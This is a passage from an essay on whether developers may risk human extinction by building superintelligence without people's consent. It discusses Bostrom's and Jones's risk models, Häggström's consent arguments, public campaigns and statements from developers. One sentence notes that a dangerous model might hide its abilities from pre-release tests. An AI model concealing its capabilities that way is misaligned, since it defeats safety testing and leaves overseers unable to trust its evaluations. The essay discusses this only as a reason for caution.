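| 20% | 10% | 7 years |
| 50% | 3% | 4 years |

In the second row, about a fifth of the people now alive die during the wait, and the rest then face a 32% chance of extinction. Very slow progress favours an immediate launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress also favours a short wait because the work is soon done.

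Bostrom then finds that discounting the future usually lengthens the wait, and so does assuming that people value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. A better quality of life after the launch shortens it. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best policy is therefore to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly run pause could drive the work into secret or military programmes, or become a permanent ban.

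### When the patient is everyone

Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to heart surgery gives a reason to seek consent, because surgeons who operate on a conscious adult without asking do wrong even if the operation was a good bet. But a heart patient can refuse surgery. Superintelligence would affect about 8 billion people at once, and anyone who would rather keep their remaining 40 years could not opt out while others went ahead.

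Heart surgery also puts only one life at stake. Without superintelligence, everyone now alive will die, but mostly at different times, and their children will carry on. A failed launch would leave nobody alive. Bostrom deliberately omits this difference because the paper considers only the interests of people who already exist. He argued in 2003 that if future people count too, even very long delays could be worthwhile to reduce the risk of extinction.

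The paper notes that its "probability of doom" could also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch kills. The simple model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second launch, although it is certain to leave some people alive. Bostrom has replied that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue. That may be so, but his reply relies on the distinction between doing and allowing, which consequentialists usually reject. "Allowing" also doesn't describe the developers' role very well, since they would be launching the system themselves.

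Superintelligence would pass the "no expected losers" rule if Bostrom's figures were right, because everyone's life expectancy would rise. It would still fail any version of the constraint that requires consent for a catastrophic risk. This verdict rests on the claim that people may refuse a gamble with their own lives even when the odds favour them. The rights of a minority who get nothing largely explain the case against B, but they don't explain the verdict on superintelligence.

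### Young and old

Averages also don't show that people's interests conflict. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait.

His timing formula gives very different launch dates for people with different life expectancies. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls each year by 5% of its current level. Someone with an average of 10 years left should want to launch at any risk below 66%, and therefore today. A child with an average of 70 years left should want to wait about 17 years, until the risk is down to 21%. By then, more than four-fifths of the people who had an average of 10 years left would be dead. The model treats each person's yearly chance of death as constant, which is unrealistic for a child.

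An immediate launch would therefore expose the child to much more danger than waiting would, for the sake of people who cannot wait. It would still raise the child's life expectancy compared with never launching. Whether the old would be shifting risk onto the young again depends on which alternative is used as the baseline.

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since people close to death are among the worst off. Someone who thinks a person of eighty has had a fair share of life would reach the opposite conclusion. Bostrom rejects that view, partly because old age may seem to offer little only because it now brings illness and loneliness. He grants that grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but thinks this roughly cancels out because younger people want their parents and grandparents to live.

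### Jones's economic model

The economist Charles Jones reaches much more cautious results when the main benefit is wealth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposes that advanced AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending human life. He stresses that the 1% is made up for illustration.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. Another year of AI-driven growth adds 10% to consumption. It also costs a 1% chance of losing everything, so it is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption:

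- If each doubling of consumption is equally good, people should use the AI for 40 years. They become 55 times richer and accept a 1 in 3 chance of extinction.
- If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that even infinite wealth brings only limited well-being, people should stop after four and a half years. They are then 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not use the AI at all, on either assumption.

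A second model has a single risk at the start and allows AI to extend lives. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. The higher the risk aversion number, the faster extra consumption loses value.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the bottom two rows, unlimited wealth hardly changes the answer, but halving the death rate changes it enormously. People with plenty of money still want more years to enjoy it. Bostrom's results also depend mainly on longer life, though he assumes a life expectancy of 1,400 years and Jones assumes 200.

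If AI brings only wealth, giving future generations more weight by discounting the future less lowers the model's limit on acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, assuming a risk aversion of 2 and infinite consumption. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would live longer. This result depends on counting their extra years as a benefit large enough to justify risking that they never exist.

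Jones also finds that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them. A single worldwide limit on risk would therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others, and a single launch date would have a similar problem.

The main assumption in Jones's (2025) slides is that each person dies from cancer or from AI, and only the total risk matters. The model therefore treats a 10% chance of extinction the same as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which could justify stricter limits.

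Weighing total benefits can also favour caution. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) reasons that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of America's economic output per head. Some of the risk is unavoidable, and spending may not be very effective. Even so, in most of the scenarios Jones considers, it is worth spending at least 1% of national income every year to reduce the risk, without counting future generations. A consequentialist could therefore agree with supporters of the constraint that society does far too little about AI risk, but reject their reason.

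### The taxi and the Faust parameter

Neither Bostrom's models nor Jones's have a term for consent. The mathematician Olle Häggström begins his 2025 paper with a taxi driver who asks for a passenger's consent to a risk. The taxi, which is also carrying two of the passenger's close relatives, comes to a bridge that has started to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would refuse.

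Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to release GPT-5 when the paper appeared. He sees three differences. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe. The stakes are vastly higher, for good and ill. And Altman has asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives may be at risk for their consent. Häggström thinks all three give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. Whether the higher stakes do so is debatable, because the possible benefits of AI are also far greater than five minutes saved, and a consequentialist would weigh them against the risk.

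Häggström accepts some risk. Crossing a street might set off a chain of events that ends in a world war, and nobody should stay at home for that reason. But even a one in a million chance of killing everyone means 8,000 expected deaths. He gives that figure great weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because philosophers disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

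The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in return for continued AI development. He sets his own at 2%, arguing that humanity faces many other threats that AI might help it survive. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but says it is far below the current risk, which he puts at more than 10%. He adds that limiting the risk from each new model to 2% would not keep the total risk low, because the risks accumulate with each release.

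A Faust parameter describes how much risk one person would accept, but it doesn't determine what a company may do to people with different parameters. If every person had a veto, the lowest parameter in the world, which is surely zero, would set the limit. In a majority vote, the median parameter would set it. Suppose 51% of people would accept a 2% risk and the other 49% would accept none. A launch with a 1% risk would win the vote, and nearly 4 billion people would face a danger they had rejected.

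Häggström accepts this kind of outcome. Because of the veto problem, he thinks individual informed consent is badly suited to technologies that affect whole societies. But he argues that AI companies still need democratic consent, and would need it even without a danger of extinction, because success would transform work and most of the rest of life. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it, and he saw none in 2025.

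He also puts the burden of proof on the companies. They test models for dangerous abilities before release, but they cannot test every situation, and a dangerous model may be clever enough to hide what it can do. The first nuclear test, in 1945, is a partial precedent. Physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, thought it very unlikely, and went ahead despite some doubt.

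### Häggström's answer to Bostrom

Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* (2026) objected that Bostrom's paper "says not a word about consent", an omission he called shockingly elitist. He conceded that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a total ban, but he wanted the consent of at least "a solid majority of the world's population".

Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom calculates what would be good for people instead of finding out what they want. He expects that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd, and that few would accept even 1%. Many people also care about future generations, whom Bostrom's paper leaves out. It would be paternalistic to launch superintelligent AI on the grounds that people are confused and would choose differently after more thought, when everyone's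 lives are at stake.

Bostrom can reply that he was not making policy, and that voters might want to know how a launch would affect their life expectancy. Häggström anticipates this defence and calls it a way of avoiding responsibility, since Bostrom chose to publish this analysis first and consider future generations later. That criticism is partly unfair, because Bostrom's paper states its limits clearly, but Häggström is right that calculating people's interests doesn't show who has the authority to gamble with them.

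His own standard still falls well short of the constraint. If 60% of the world's adults agreed to a launch, the other 40% would bear a catastrophic risk without consenting to it. Children could not vote, although by Bostrom's reasoning they have the most to gain from waiting.

### Public demands

Since 2025, campaigners have made similar demands. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter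 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, including five from Nobel laureates.

Like the constraint, the Statement rules out an option before anyone weighs its benefits. It is stricter than the constraint because it also requires a scientific consensus on safety, but weaker because "buy-in" describes a population's attitude and gives no individual a right to refuse. It also doesn't specify which public has to agree, or how large a majority would count as strong. The organisers used language closer to consent in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, where they complained that companies were proceeding without "broad public consent".

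Polling also supported them. Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action* reports the institute's finding that about 64% of Americans thought nobody should build superintelligence until it was proven safe or controllable. Only 5% favoured rapid, unregulated development of advanced AI. The institute campaigns on the issue, and a poll of one country cannot represent the world, but the results weaken any claim that the public has tacitly agreed.

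Two essays from September 2026 blame the people who run AI companies. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* calls it tyranny to build such a powerful technology without people's permission. It gives the example of a fertiliser company whose chief executive announces that a new product might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities, it argues, would step in at once, even if the fertiliser greatly improved crops. The essay also argues that companies would stop improving AI if they did what the public wanted, citing surveys that show widespread dislike and worry. That goes too far, because people can worry about a technology, or dislike how companies use it, without wanting all progress on it to end.

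AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) focuses more on the moral theory behind the gamble. It argues that many influential people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest possible sum of well-being. If AIs can feel pleasure, and far more of it than humans can, a utilitarian might risk human extinction to fill the universe with happy AIs. The essay argues that governments should stop a small group from gambling with civilisation, but it objects on democratic grounds and doesn't use the word "consent".

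Its evidence about motives is thin. It relies partly on personal and professional ties, and on one researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AIs would be morally better than humans. It also concedes that perhaps none of the people it names want humanity to end. The objection doesn't apply to Bostrom's 2026 paper, which counts only the interests of people alive today and leaves the welfare of AIs aside.

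Some legal scholars would protect people without asking for their consent. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the right to life in international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about how likely it is. Such a duty could protect children and others who have no vote.

### What the developers say

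The heads of the leading companies have acknowledged the danger. In 2023 Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Both signed a public statement that year about the risk of extinction from AI. Some of their staff think these leaders still don't take the danger seriously enough. Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* that a researcher left Anthropic, warning that the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of the race to superintelligence.

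Part of their public case for continuing is the enormous benefits Amodei expects, with a century of scientific progress compressed into a decade. In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he discusses the dangers at length but is sceptical of theoretical arguments that AI will inevitably destroy humanity. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat stories about them turn out to be wrong. Häggström replies that if Amodei's experience gives grounds for optimism, he should explain them. Even a good explanation would not remove the risk that Amodei acknowledges.

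Both men also appeal to democracy. Amodei wants democracies to have powerful AI so that they can resist autocracies. Altman has said that "we have to work within the democratic process", even if it is slow and messy. In 2016 he told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to let large parts of the world "elect representatives to a new governance board", because if he were in other people's place he would wonder why the company got to decide what happened to him. Truthdig points out that no such board exists. In the 2016 remark, Altman concedes much of what the critics say about consent. Amodei's argument is no answer to them, because a country can be democratic without its citizens ever having voted on superintelligence.

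The argument from competition is harder to dismiss. In 2019 Altman said that "technology happens because it is possible", and Häggström suspects that many developers reason that someone else will build superintelligence if they don't. If so, a company that stopped would not make anyone safer, and a more careless one might take its place. Compared with what would otherwise happen, a company that continues shifts no risk onto the public. The private company that would have built dam B in the government's place had the same excuse. But every company in the race can make this excuse by pointing to the others, and together they create the whole danger. At most, the excuse shows that one company achieves little by stopping alone. It gives none of them a reason to oppose a binding agreement that would stop them all, which is what Häggström wants, starting with regulation in the United States.
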